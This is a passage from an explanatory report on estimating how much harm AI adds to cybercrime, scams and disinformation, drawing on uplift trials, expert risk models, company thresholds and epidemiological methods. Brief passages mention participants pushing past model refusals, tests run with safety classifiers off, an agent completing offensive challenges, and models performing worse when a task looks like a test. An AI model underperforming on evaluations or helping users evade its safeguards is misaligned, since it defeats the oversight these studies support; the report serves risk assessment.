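Britain's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a similar trial on cyberattacks. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to carry out three attacks from start to finish on practice systems. Half could use AI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

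AI made no statistically significant difference to most completion rates. On the easiest attack, it raised the share who finished by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so completion rates there could hardly differ. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people the basic skills or motivation to keep going more than it helped them at every stage.

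Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither figure is statistically significant. Both also compare only people who finished, and random assignment doesn't ensure that finishers with and without AI were equally able. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, the comparison may understate how much it sped people up.

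Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. So this trial measured what a criminal gets from the product on sale, with its safeguards on, while Hong and colleagues tested models with the classifiers off, which shows what a criminal could get by evading the safeguards.

Within months, newer AI had made the result obsolete. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands by itself. Using models from early 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The AI that could do this was already on sale when the original trial came out in late May.

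Sperisen and colleagues had no control group, but a large effect is visible without one because almost every human failed the hard challenges and the agent failed none. The practice systems had no active defenders, so the test can't show how often such attacks would work against a company that defends itself, or how many people would attempt them.

Some companies have used trial results to help decide whether a model is dangerous, which puts a lot of weight on small samples. Anterola and colleagues point to Anthropic's trials with biology experts, where the warning level was a doubling of the participants' scores. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Without confidence intervals, nobody can tell whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was below 2, or whether Opus 4.6 was in fact less helpful. Models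 may also perform worse when a task looks like a test.

### Attempts, success and harm

Trials mostly estimate how AI changes a person's chance of success. To estimate the harm, an assessor also needs to know how many people try and how much harm each success causes. A risk model multiplies the three, as in the calculation for the telephone gang.

Suppose that without AI, criminals attempt a certain kind of theft 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. With AI, they make 2,000 attempts and 2.5% succeed.

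| | Attempts | Chance of success | Successes | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $1 million |
| Only the attempts change | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | $2 million |
| Only the chance changes | 1,000 | 2.5% | 25 | $1.25 million |
| With AI | 2,000 | 2.5% | 50 | $2.5 million |

AI adds $1.5 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $1 million, and the better chance alone $0.25 million. The remaining $0.25 million comes from the 1,000 extra attempts succeeding at the higher rate, so it belongs to neither change alone. (The Shapley method would share it out.)

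This matters when someone proposes a safeguard. If a limit on automated messages brought the attempts back to 1,000, harm would fall by $1.25 million, to $1.25 million. If a filter instead brought the chance of success back to 2%, harm would fall by $0.5 million, to $2 million. These savings add up to $1.75 million, but each includes the joint $0.25 million. Using both safeguards would therefore save only $1.5 million, the amount of harm AI added.

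The chance of success usually depends on several steps. Suppose a thief has a 40% chance of getting into a company's network, a 25% chance of then staying unnoticed and a 20% chance of then persuading the company to pay. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of success. Each chance has to be estimated among attackers who got through the earlier steps. Otherwise the estimate will be wrong in the same way as in the scripts example, which predicted 30 thefts when there were 12.

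Alternative routes combine differently. If the thief can get in either by tricking an employee (a 20% chance) or through a flaw in the software (25%), and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is

1 − (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.25) = 40%

If AI doubles the second chance to 50%, the chance of getting in rises to 60%, and the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. That raises the success rate by only half, because some attackers who get in with AI's help would have got in by the other route anyway.

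### Nine cyberattacks and nine experts

The most detailed public models of this kind come from SaferAI, a research organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine scenarios, from hobbyists sending fraudulent e-mails to a state stealing secrets. Murray and colleagues describe the method in six steps: choosing the scenarios, breaking each into factors, estimating what each factor would be without AI, picking measurable signs of what an AI can do, asking experts what those signs imply for each factor, and combining the answers.

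SaferAI measured AI capability with two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. It set the level of AI at the best public results as of October 2025, which were 55% of tasks solved on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Experts then estimated, for example, how likely a ransomware gang would be to break into a small company using an AI that could solve tests up to a given difficulty.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For each factor and each level of difficulty, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert made 50 of these sets of estimates. The experts then met to discuss their disagreements and estimated everything again.

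Asking people to do this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight. It described five imaginary experts to the model and asked it to answer as each one. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible ones.

A computer then combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. It picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. The result is a spread of possible harms instead of a single figure.

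Expected harm was higher with AI in seven of the nine scenarios. SaferAI kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help by more than a negligible amount, so this doesn't show that AI increases harm in seven ninths of cybercrime. The level of AI it modelled is also out of date. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench as a measure in July 2026 because models were already solving about 93% of it. SaferAI also ran a version for an AI that can solve all the tests, and the estimated harm was higher still.

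The two scenarios in which estimated harm fell were state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools of the time would hinder or mislead skilled attackers. That is possible, but skilled attackers can stop using a tool that doesn't help them, so it is hard to see why the harm would stay below the baseline.

The other reason lies in the arithmetic. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, SaferAI used a distribution with this mean:

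mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline ransom is most likely $1 million but could be anything from nothing to $20 million, with a mean of $4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that with AI the most likely ransom rises to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2.5 million, with a mean of $1.3 million. The most likely ransom has risen by 20%, but the mean in the model has fallen by about two thirds. SaferAI found that the simulated experts did tend to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, so at least part of the fall comes from how they answered the question.

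In the one scenario that human and simulated experts both estimated, their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth. If the human experts' were, the other eight models probably understate what AI adds. SaferAI itself advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

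### From a company's threshold to dollars

Companies' thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities are hard to compare because they measure different things. OpenAI's "High" level depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google's threshold depends on the harm that would follow. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues try to express both in one unit, dollars of extra harm per year.

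They start from the estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they assume how many extra attempts AI would bring and how often those would succeed. Ransomware against large companies begins with 50,000 attempts a year and a cost of $4 million per success. They assume that AI adds 10% more attempts. For the chance of success they use 60%, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company's network in 6 of 10 tries:

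5,000 extra attempts × 60% × $4 million = $12 billion a year

All ten kinds add up to $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through its developer's online service. Scaling this figure gives estimates for other ways of releasing the model.

| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
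| Anyone, through the service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only customers whom the developer has vetted | $0.32 billion |
| Only the developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

The comparison figure is SB 53's $1 billion, although the law sets it for a single incident and the totals here are yearly. To keep the yearly total below $1 billion, a developer's safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what open access gives them.

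Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. The scaling for each kind of release, including the doubling for downloadable models, has no source. They also acknowledge that their 60% estimate of the chance that a complete attack succeeds is far higher than the 8.4% they got by multiplying the chances of the separate steps, using SaferAI's figures for ransomware against small companies. With 8.4%, the total would be about $52 billion.

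The method also leaves out any improvement in attempts that criminals would have made anyway, and counts only the harm from extra attempts. In the example of the 1,000 thefts, it would count $1.25 million of the $1.5 million. In the ransomware case, if the existing 50,000 attempts also succeeded 60% of the time instead of the assumed 50%, they would add another $20 billion, more than the extra attempts do.

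Most of the $67.9 billion has little to do with the ability the thresholds describe. On the same assumptions, a model that never got through the simulated network would still add $49.9 billion, mainly through ordinary crimes such as fraudulent e-mails. So a regulator could not use the total to decide which models to worry about. Anterola and colleagues seem to recognise this, because their proposed minimum threshold doesn't rely on the dollar figures. It would require stronger safeguards for any model that, given a fixed amount of computing, completes the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero.

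To keep a single lucky run from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This requirement has no effect with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose. One success in ten tries gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so one lucky run would still trigger the rule. Requiring at least two or three successes would do what they intended.

For biological weapons they set no threshold. Cybercrime happens constantly, so a bad estimate can in principle be corrected against records. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how many people try, how often they succeed or how much harm follows, so expert estimates of these things cannot be checked.

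### Defenders, switching and disagreement

Most of these calculations leave out defenders' use of AI. SaferAI did so because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues set the benefit to defenders at zero, then tested how much that assumption matters. About 73% of their total comes from mass crimes such as fraudulent e-mails and common malware, where they think defenders' AI is most advanced. If defenders prevented half of the added harm from these crimes, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If they prevented all of it, about $18 billion would remain, still far above $1 billion.

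This is a good reply if the question is whether attackers' use of AI adds more than $1 billion. It doesn't settle whether AI makes cybercrime worse overall, because defenders' AI can also prevent attacks that don't use AI. Cutting the $500 billion baseline of ordinary cybercrime by about 14% would cancel out the added $67.9 billion.

If AI makes one kind of theft more profitable, some offenders will switch to it from another kind. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 extra attempts in the earlier example came from gangs that gave up a different theft with the same 2% chance of success and $50,000 loss. The thefts they gave up would have cost victims $0.6 million anyway, so AI added $0.9 million, not $1.5 million. A model of a single crime leaves out this switching, and adding up separate models of ten crimes can count the same harm twice, for example when stolen passwords are later used for ransomware.

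Risk models can also underestimate what AI adds. When a crime starts to pay better, more people may take it up than the experts allowed for, and a fully automated attacker could make far more attempts than human criminals could. Modellers can add links between the factors to capture such effects, but each link requires another estimate, usually made without data. It may be better to leave the links out and say so than to add several that nobody can defend.

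Modellers' most convincing reply is to the objection that experts disagree. SaferAI's nine experts differed most on quantities, and their estimates spread further apart as the tests got harder. One estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Some whose estimates were far from the rest of the group's still gave narrow ranges, which suggests overconfidence. But an expert who said only that AI "significantly" increases ransomware could be just as wrong, and nobody could find the mistake. When each step has a number, two people who disagree about the total can see whether they disagree about the number of gangs or about how often break-ins succeed.

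Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can be visibly wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and the yearly figures don't change, someone can investigate why. This check doesn't work for the $67.9 billion, because the rise is only 14% and a survey of 10,000 people would probably miss even a 20% rise.

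## Working out when faster means more harm

In a risk model that covers one year, every extra theft that year counts as harm added by AI. Some of those thefts might have happened the next year anyway, in which case AI only brought them forward. To tell extra harm from early harm, an assessor has to find out what limited the harm before AI sped it up. Offenders may have been short of victims or working hours, or defenders may often have acted in time.

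### When the victims run out

Suppose 1,000 people in a country would fall for a certain scam, and nobody falls for it twice. Criminals reach 100 of them a year without AI and 200 a year with it. If P is the number of possible victims, v the number the criminals reach in a year and T the number of years, then

victims by year T = the smaller of P and v × T

After five years, the criminals have robbed 500 people without AI and all 1,000 with it, so AI has added 500 victims. After ten years the total is 1,000 either way, so AI has added none. But the victims lost their money 2.5 years sooner on average, because the average theft came after 2.5 years with AI instead of 5.

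New people usually keep becoming possible victims. If 50 more do so each year, perhaps because they have just opened their first bank account, the gap peaks at about 667 victims in the seventh year and doesn't close until the twentieth.

There are signs when the pool of victims is limited. Each call brings in less as callers work through the list, and they go back to people they have already tried. Thefts also drop after a burst, because the callers have already robbed the people they would otherwise be reaching during the lull.

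Epidemiologists have looked for the same lull after heat waves. Deaths rise in very hot weather, but if many of the people who died would have died within weeks anyway, deaths should soon fall below normal. Researchers call this harvesting, or mortality displacement, and they disagree about its size. Rehill, Armstrong and Wilkinson (2015), in *Clarifying life lost due to cold and heat*, cite estimates ranging from 70% of heat deaths in 15 European cities to under 10% in the French heat wave of 2003.

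A lull in deaths that lasts many months is hard to see in daily figures, so Rehill and colleagues compared whole years. They matched 57 years of deaths in London, about 3.5 million, with how cold and how hot each year was. If cold weather had only brought deaths forward by a few months, the yearly totals would not have changed. But deaths rose by 2.3% for each extra degree of cold averaged over the year, so most of the people who died of cold had probably lost at least six months of life. There were too few hot days in London to tell whether the same was true of heat. The estimate for each extra degree ranged from 2.9% fewer deaths to 6.5% more.

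Armstrong, Bell and colleagues, in *Longer-Term Impact of High and Low Temperature on Mortality*, repeated the exercise in 278 places in 12 countries. They compared the number of deaths attributed to temperature using daily figures with the rise in yearly totals. A score of 1 means that all those deaths came at least a year early, and a score of 0 means that none did. The average was 0.8 for heat and 1.1 for cold, but the scores for heat in the United States and Canada were zero or below, so heat there may have brought some deaths forward by only a few months.

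The pool of people at risk can also shrink or grow. In Brisbane, heat had a stronger effect on deaths in summers that followed winters with few deaths, according to *Assessment of Short- and Long-Term Mortality Displacement in Heat-Related Deaths in Brisbane*, presumably because more frail people had survived the winter. Kannankeril Joseph, Conte Keivabu and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Effect and Extreme Temperature-Related Mortality in Italy*, found some displacement among people aged 60 and over on moderately warm days. Extremely hot days still raised deaths significantly after a deadly winter, which suggests that extreme heat also kills people who were not close to death. AI could also enlarge the pool of victims. If a more convincing scam script fools 300 people whom the old one would never have fooled, those 300 thefts are extra no matter how long a period the assessor counts.

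An assessor of scams is unlikely to see a lull as clearly as these researchers did, because almost every death is registered, whereas most cybercrime goes unreported. A fall in complaints after a busy spell could mean that the scammers had run out of victims or that people had stopped complaining. Records seized from the criminals would be better evidence, since a gang that still has thousands of uncalled numbers on its list isn't short of victims.

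### When the offenders run out of hours

A gang with a long list of people to call is limited by its own labour. Suppose it has four callers who each work 160 hours a month, and finding one victim takes 64 hours of work.

victims per month = hours available ÷ hours per victim = 640 ÷ 64 = 10

If AI halves the hours a gang spends on each victim, the gang finds 20 victims a month instead of 10 for as long as its list lasts. If the list lasts ten years, the gang robs 1,200 more people.

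This assumes that the callers spend the time they save on more calls. If they go home early, or the boss dismisses two of them to save on wages, the gang still finds ten victims. An assessor can look for signs that labour was the limit, such as the gang recruiting before it had AI or never finishing its call list. If calls double and the number of victims per call holds steady, the pool of potential victims is not yet running out.

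AI rarely speeds up every part of the work. Suppose a fifth of the callers' time goes on writing scripts and looking up victims, and AI makes that part ten times faster. If f is its share of the time and k is how many times faster it becomes,

time still needed = (1 − f) + f ÷ k = 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82

The gang saves 18% of its time, and it would save only 20% if AI did the writing instantly. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. With the time it saves, the gang could find about 22% more victims, or 12 a month instead of 10. The "tenfold speed-up" applies only to the writing, so reporting it for the whole scam would greatly overstate AI's effect.

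Even 12 is too many if different people do different jobs. The callers might win over 12 people a month, while the accomplices who move the money can empty only ten accounts before the banks catch up with them. Moving the money is then the binding step, meaning the one that limits how fast or how often the gang can complete the whole process.

victims per month = the capacity of the slowest step

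Faster calling adds no thefts in this case. If instead the accomplices could handle 14 accounts and the callers were the slow ones, doubling the callers' speed from 10 victims to 20 would raise thefts from 10 to 14, and collecting would replace calling as the bottleneck.

Work piles up in front of a binding step. For example, an assessor might find messages in which the boss tells callers to wait until a bank account is free. If many gangs speed up their calls at once, the price criminals pay to borrow an account should also rise. That may attract more people willing to lend their accounts, so a step that binds this year may not bind next year. A finding that AI added nothing should therefore include the date it applies to.

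### A race against repair

Some attacks succeed only if the attacker finishes before the defender. A company learns of a flaw in its software and starts to fix it, while a gang works on a way to exploit it. Suppose each side's chance of finishing on a given day stays the same however long it has already been at work. Statisticians say that such times follow an exponential distribution. If a and r are the rates at which attacks and repairs finish, the first finish comes at a combined rate of a + r, and the attacker's share of first finishes is

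chance that the attack comes first = a ÷ (a + r) = repair time ÷ (attack time + repair time)

The times here are averages. In every row of the table, AI makes the attacker three times as fast, and the defender still takes 30 days.

| Average attack time | Chance that the attack wins | Extra successes per 100 races |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days, cut to 100 | 9%, rising to 23% | 14 |
| 30 days, cut to 10 | 50%, rising to 75% | 25 |
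| 3 days, cut to 1 | 91%, rising to 97% | 6 |

Tripling an attacker's speed always triples their odds of winning. If the odds were even, they become 3 to 1, and the attacker wins an additional quarter of all races. An attacker who already had odds of 10 to 1 has few more races to win. Attack times have shortened in recent years, so an assessor needs a current figure to know which row applies.

The constant daily chance of repair is a simplification. If every repair took exactly 30 days, an attack cut from 40 days to 20 would go from always failing to always succeeding, and cutting it again to 10 would not change the outcome. Real repair times vary widely, and some companies never fix a flaw. Against those companies, a faster attack comes earlier but is no more likely to succeed. An assessor can check whether attackers were racing against repairs by looking for targets that escaped because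 they had made the repair in time. If there are none, repairs were not stopping attacks.

AI may speed up repairs as well. If it makes both sides three times as fast, the threes cancel:

3a ÷ (3a + 3r) = a ÷ (a + r)

An attack that won half its races before AI still wins half of them. An assessor who measured only the attackers' gain would wrongly predict 25 extra successes in every 100 races.

Giving both sides the same AI doesn't guarantee this result. Suppose the company spends 10 of its 30 days writing the fix and the other 20 waiting for a night when it can shut its systems down. AI that triples the speed of writing only cuts the repair time to 23.3 days, because it doesn't shorten the wait. The attacker, who now needs 10 days, still wins about 70% of the races. If attackers also use the time they save to start twice as many races, they win twice as many at the same 50%. If there are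 200 races a year and attackers have the AI for a year before defenders do, they win about 50 extra races, and defenders cannot undo those losses by catching up later.

### Moving a growing harm forward

Suppose losses from a scam are growing by 26% a year, which doubles them about every three years. AI then brings the whole process forward by six months, so that the losses due next June arrive this December. If g is the yearly growth and s the shift in years,

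rise at every date = (1 + g)^s − 1 = 1.26^0.5 − 1 = 12%

The shift adds the same percentage to losses for as long as the growth lasts, so the gap in dollars widens. On losses of $100 million a year, the shift adds $12 million. Five years later, losses without AI would be $318 million a year, and the shift would add $39 million.

After a shift like this, losses jump once and then grow at their old rate. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, the lines with and without AI run parallel. If AI instead raised the growth rate, say from 26% to 30%, the lines would spread apart, and losses would be 3% higher than without AI after one year and 17% higher after five. Fast growth eventually ends because the scam runs short of people it hasn't reached. The two lines then meet at the top, and the process should be treated as a limited pool instead of a growing one.

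Epidemiologists do this calculation in reverse. They often know how much a risk factor raises the rate of a disease and want to express the rise as a length of time. The rate advancement period, which Brenner and colleagues proposed in 1993, is how much sooner people exposed to a risk factor reach a given rate of disease than people who are not exposed. Liese, Hense and colleagues (2000), in *Assessing the Impact of Classical Risk Factors on Myocardial Infarction*, estimated it from 1,014 men aged 45 to 64 in and around the German city of Augsburg, 81 of whom had a first heart attack over 11.5 years. Smoking multiplied the rate by about 2.3, and each extra year of age multiplied it by about 1.082. Dividing the logarithms gives

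rate advancement period = ln 2.3 ÷ ln 1.082 = 0.83 ÷ 0.079 = 10.5 years

A smoker of 50 had roughly the heart attack risk of a nonsmoker of 60 or 61, a difference of about 10.5 years. Because the study recorded so few heart attacks, the plausible range was about 3 to 18 years. The difference is between the two groups, and it doesn't mean that each smoker's heart attack came 10.5 years early, since most of the smokers had none.

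The same conversion works for AI and crime. If losses were already growing by 26% a year and AI raises them by 10%, they reach a given level about five months early. If they were growing by 5% a year, the same 10% puts them almost two years ahead. So even if AI has "only" brought a crime wave forward by a few months, the increase in losses may be large. The conversion means little for a crime whose losses rise one year and fall the next, because it depends on steady growth. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* makes the same point about disease rates that do not climb steadily with age.

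### Why the usual fraction misses early cases

An attributable fraction calculated from a risk ratio leaves out any case that would have happened later in the same period without the exposure. Greenland and Robins illustrated this in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988) with a hypothetical group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and a perfect comparison group shows that 18 would have done so without the radiation. The usual fraction is therefore 6 ÷ 24, or 25%.

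Two explanations fit these numbers. The radiation may have given leukaemia to six men who would otherwise have stayed well, and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, harming all 24 men. There would still be six extra cases, because without the radiation the six men who fell ill in the last five years of the period would have been healthy at the end of it.

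Greenland and Robins call a case "excess" if it would not have happened by the end of the period without the exposure, and "etiologic" if the exposure played any part in causing it. Excess cases make up 25% of the total in both stories, while etiologic cases make up 25% in one and 100% in the other. A larger study would not settle which story is true, because both predict the same counts. Telling them apart requires knowledge of how radiation causes the disease.

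AI-attributable harm is the number of cases beyond those that would have happened without AI. If the telephone gang uses AI to finish its monthly list early, none of its ten victims is an excess case at the end of the month, even if AI made every theft happen sooner.

Excess cases also disappear if the period is long enough. Greenland and Robins give the example of Americans born in 1860 who developed rabies, which was then always fatal. Rabies killed all of them, but they would all have been dead 120 years later anyway, so by then the excess is zero.

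Using death rates instead of counts does not correct the fraction. In another of their examples, an exposure halves everyone's lifespan. It harms everybody, so the etiologic share is 100%. The death rate doubles, and the usual formula gives 50% for a ratio of 2. Counting deaths up to the average lifespan of unexposed people gives 27%. In *Response to*, a reply to critics of a World Health Organization project on air pollution, Héroux, Anderson and colleagues (2017) accepted that the formula can give too many or too few attributable cases, and said they preferred to calculate years of life lost.

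The choice matters in court. Some American lawmakers in the 1980s wanted to compensate cancer victims in full only if there was more than a 50% chance that radiation had caused their illness. Under a rule like that, a court relying on the 25% would award the 24 men nothing, even if the radiation had made every one of them ill five years early.

Knowing the etiologic share would still not show how much time anyone lost. Greenland and Robins imagine a soldier whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell lands in his trench. He counts as a victim of the machine gun just as much as a man who would otherwise have lived another 70 years. Where timing matters, they recommend measuring the lost time directly, which is often easier. In the scam with 1,000 possible victims, the gap between the two running totals adds up to 2,500 victim-years over the ten years, or an average of 2.5 years per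 person. This calculation requires a good comparison group, but the assessor doesn't need to know which victims were scammed sooner because of AI.

The assessor also cannot work out the number of victims from the total time lost. *The Mortality Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Air Pollution* (2010), by COMEAP, the committee that advises the British government on air pollution, put the loss for 2008 at 340,000 years of life, "equivalent to" nearly 29,000 deaths. The same total could mean that 29,000 people each lost 11½ years, that 200,000 each lost about two years, or that everyone who died that year lost six months. COMEAP thought the second possibility more reasonable, though speculative, and the other two very unlikely.

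In 2016 the Royal College of Physicians wrote that inhaling particulates "causes around 29,000 deaths" a year, as the Winton Centre's *Does air pollution kill 40,000 people each year in the UK?* recounts. Clean air would cut yearly deaths at first, but the number would climb back because everyone dies eventually. The figure is therefore not a count of people whom clean air would save each year, though a reader would naturally take it that way. In *Analysis of air pollution mortality in terms of life expectancy changes*, Rabl (2006) shows that in a population with a steady birth rate, yearly deaths return to their old level while the gain in life expectancy is permanent. Rabl also argues that nobody can count the deaths that a spell of pollution brings forward, but that the average amount of life lost can be measured.

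Official counts of heat deaths depend on choices of this kind. The UK Health Security Agency's *Quality and methodology information* (2026) explains that the agency compares daily deaths during a hot spell in England with the average over the 14 days before and the 14 days after. If the heat has brought some deaths forward by a week or two, deaths in the days afterwards will be unusually low, which lowers the average and overstates the total. To estimate years of life lost, the agency multiplies the deaths by the average remaining life expectancy for each age group and sex. That life expectancy would be too high if heat mostly kills people who are already ill. *The health effects of hotter summers and heat waves* cites an estimate for London in which allowing for deaths that heat brought forward by only a short time cut the years of life lost to heat by 81%, from 1,914 a year to 356.

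### How long to count

Without AI, each of the five patterns in the table would have 100 victims in the first year. The table shows how many victims AI has added in total by three dates.

| Pattern | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited pool: 1,000 possible victims, twice the speed | 100 | 500 | 0 |
| Limited capacity: plenty of targets, twice the output | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
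| Race: 200 targets a year, attack time cut from 30 days to 10 against a 30-day repair | 50 | 250 | 500 |
| Faster work at a step that does not bind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm growing 26% a year, moved forward six months | 12 | 103 | 428 |

For the first five years, the limited pool and the limited capacity give the same totals. If a study ended then, counting victims would not show whether the effect was temporary or lasting. Researchers would need other evidence, such as the number of names left on the list.

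Some harms have a natural end date. Greenland and Robins give the example of a drug used in labour, where what matters is whether the baby is alive at the end of the delivery. For an election, the date is polling day. If AI spreads a false story just before the vote, and the story would otherwise have spread a week later, then without AI it would have come too late to affect the vote. Telephone scams have no such date, so readers may suspect that an assessor who reports only one chose it to get a particular answer. Reporting results for two or three dates largely removes that suspicion. An assessor who expects the gap between harm with and without AI to close should also say when, and on what evidence.

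### What a delay is worth

The limited pool gives the same total after ten years, with or without AI, only if nothing else changes in the meantime. Suppose that after four years the banks introduce a check that stops the scam. Without AI the criminals have robbed 400 people, and with AI they have robbed 800. Because the scam has ended, AI has permanently added 400 victims.

The assessor may not know when the check will come. If it arrives after ten years on average, and has the same chance of arriving at every moment until it does, the expected number of victims is 632 without AI and 787 with it. AI adds 155 victims on average, although it would have added none in the end if the check never came.

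However, banks might act because of the losses, not the date. If they introduce the check as soon as the 400th victim complains, they do so after two years with AI instead of four without it, and the total is 400 either way. If the check takes another year to build, the criminals rob 100 more people in that year without AI and 200 more with it, so AI adds 100 victims. Whether speed matters here depends largely on how long the banks take to respond once they notice the problem.

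Delay also matters more when nobody can undo the harm. A hospital can restore locked files from a backup, so an attack that comes two years early causes the same week of disruption, only sooner. But nobody can make leaked medical records private again. If the hospital would have fixed the security flaw within those two years, the early attack exposes patients whose records would have stayed private for good. If the banks refund everyone robbed before their new check takes effect, most of the damage to the 400 extra theft victims is temporary.

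Supporters of restricting a model often argue that it gains time, but how much that helps depends on what people do with the time. If the banks have a budget and a launch date for their check, an assessor can estimate how many thefts a year's delay would prevent. If no defence is coming and the pool of victims is limited, a year's delay gives each victim one more year with their money before the thefts go ahead.

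## Disinformation: more material, and the question of more effect

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose, often to change how people vote. A threat model for it has four steps. A propagandist makes the material, gets it in front of people, convinces some of them, and so changes what some of them do. AI has clearly made the first step faster, but it is much harder to say how much this has affected the last step, which includes how people vote.

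Propagandists produced material on a large scale before chatbots existed. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 blog posts, memes, comments and other items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The agency reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. Each person produced only two or three items a week, so writing speed probably wasn't what limited the operation. Researchers still debate how it affected voters, so even this well-known case provides a baseline for production and reach but not for effect.

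### What a fake costs without AI

Many people expected AI fakes to flood the elections of 2024. Sayash Kapoor, who had led the work on the marginal risk of open models, and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections around the world. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their analysis as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. For each case, they asked whether someone meant to deceive and, if so, estimated what it would have cost to make something similar by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor.

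In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody meant to deceive. Some candidates used AI openly to translate their speeches, and one who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages for an AI clone of his voice to read out. This half also includes chatbots that gave voters wrong answers. Each of the other 39 would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI. One was a recorded call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Every voter heard the same recording, so a human impersonator could have made it about as easily.

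On this evidence, AI had mostly replaced other tools. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, which found that misinformation about the 2024 US election used "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut video, seven times as often as AI-made content. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact judged that AI played no outsized role that year.

Like other incident databases, WIRED's holds only cases that somebody noticed, so it could easily miss thousands of AI-written comments under news stories. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a footnote that the low total could mean either that the problem is small or that many cases are missing, though a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133 cases over a longer period.

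The cost per item also matters more as volume grows. At $300 each, all 39 deceptive fakes would have cost about $12,000, a trivial amount for a serious campaign. But 10,000 different items at that price would cost $3 million, while a chatbot can write 10,000 different posts for very little. The study gives strong evidence that single images and recordings didn't need AI, but it doesn't show the same for operations that depend on quantity.

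A cheap alternative also does not show that the person would have used it. A state or a political party would pay $300 for a useful video, but a supporter who makes one for fun in ten minutes might not, so without AI that video might not exist. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the price of a substitute, but an assessor still has to judge whether the video's maker would have paid it.

### A propaganda site changes its method

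DC Weekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet, left a record of its output before and after it adopted AI. It used invented journalists and constantly published new articles. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected almost everything the site published and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

Until September 20 of that year, the site copied articles almost word for word from a few strongly partisan outlets. It then began using one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including a comment that an article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO.

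After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had before a two-month lull that preceded the switch. Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the lull as their baseline because a comparison with the lull would have made AI's effect look bigger. The site also covered a wider mix of subjects, with their measure of variety within articles rising from 0.29 to 0.45. Guns, crime and international news took up more space. Coverage of guns and crime still rose after the researchers adjusted for articles about Israel and Ukraine, so the war that began in Israel on October 7 does not seem to explain that part of the shift.

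The researchers showed people articles from both periods in a survey experiment to test whether producing more articles had lowered their quality. The AI-assisted articles were no less persuasive.

So AI probably did more than replace a tool here. But the evidence is still a break in a trend, and Wack and colleagues say they can't rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time, such as extra staff. It is also unclear how AI would have sped up the work, because copying an article takes little effort. One likely explanation is that copying worked only with articles that already had the right slant, while AI let the operators take a neutral report or a Russian one, translate it and add the slant. They also had the model score articles for importance, which may have saved time choosing them.

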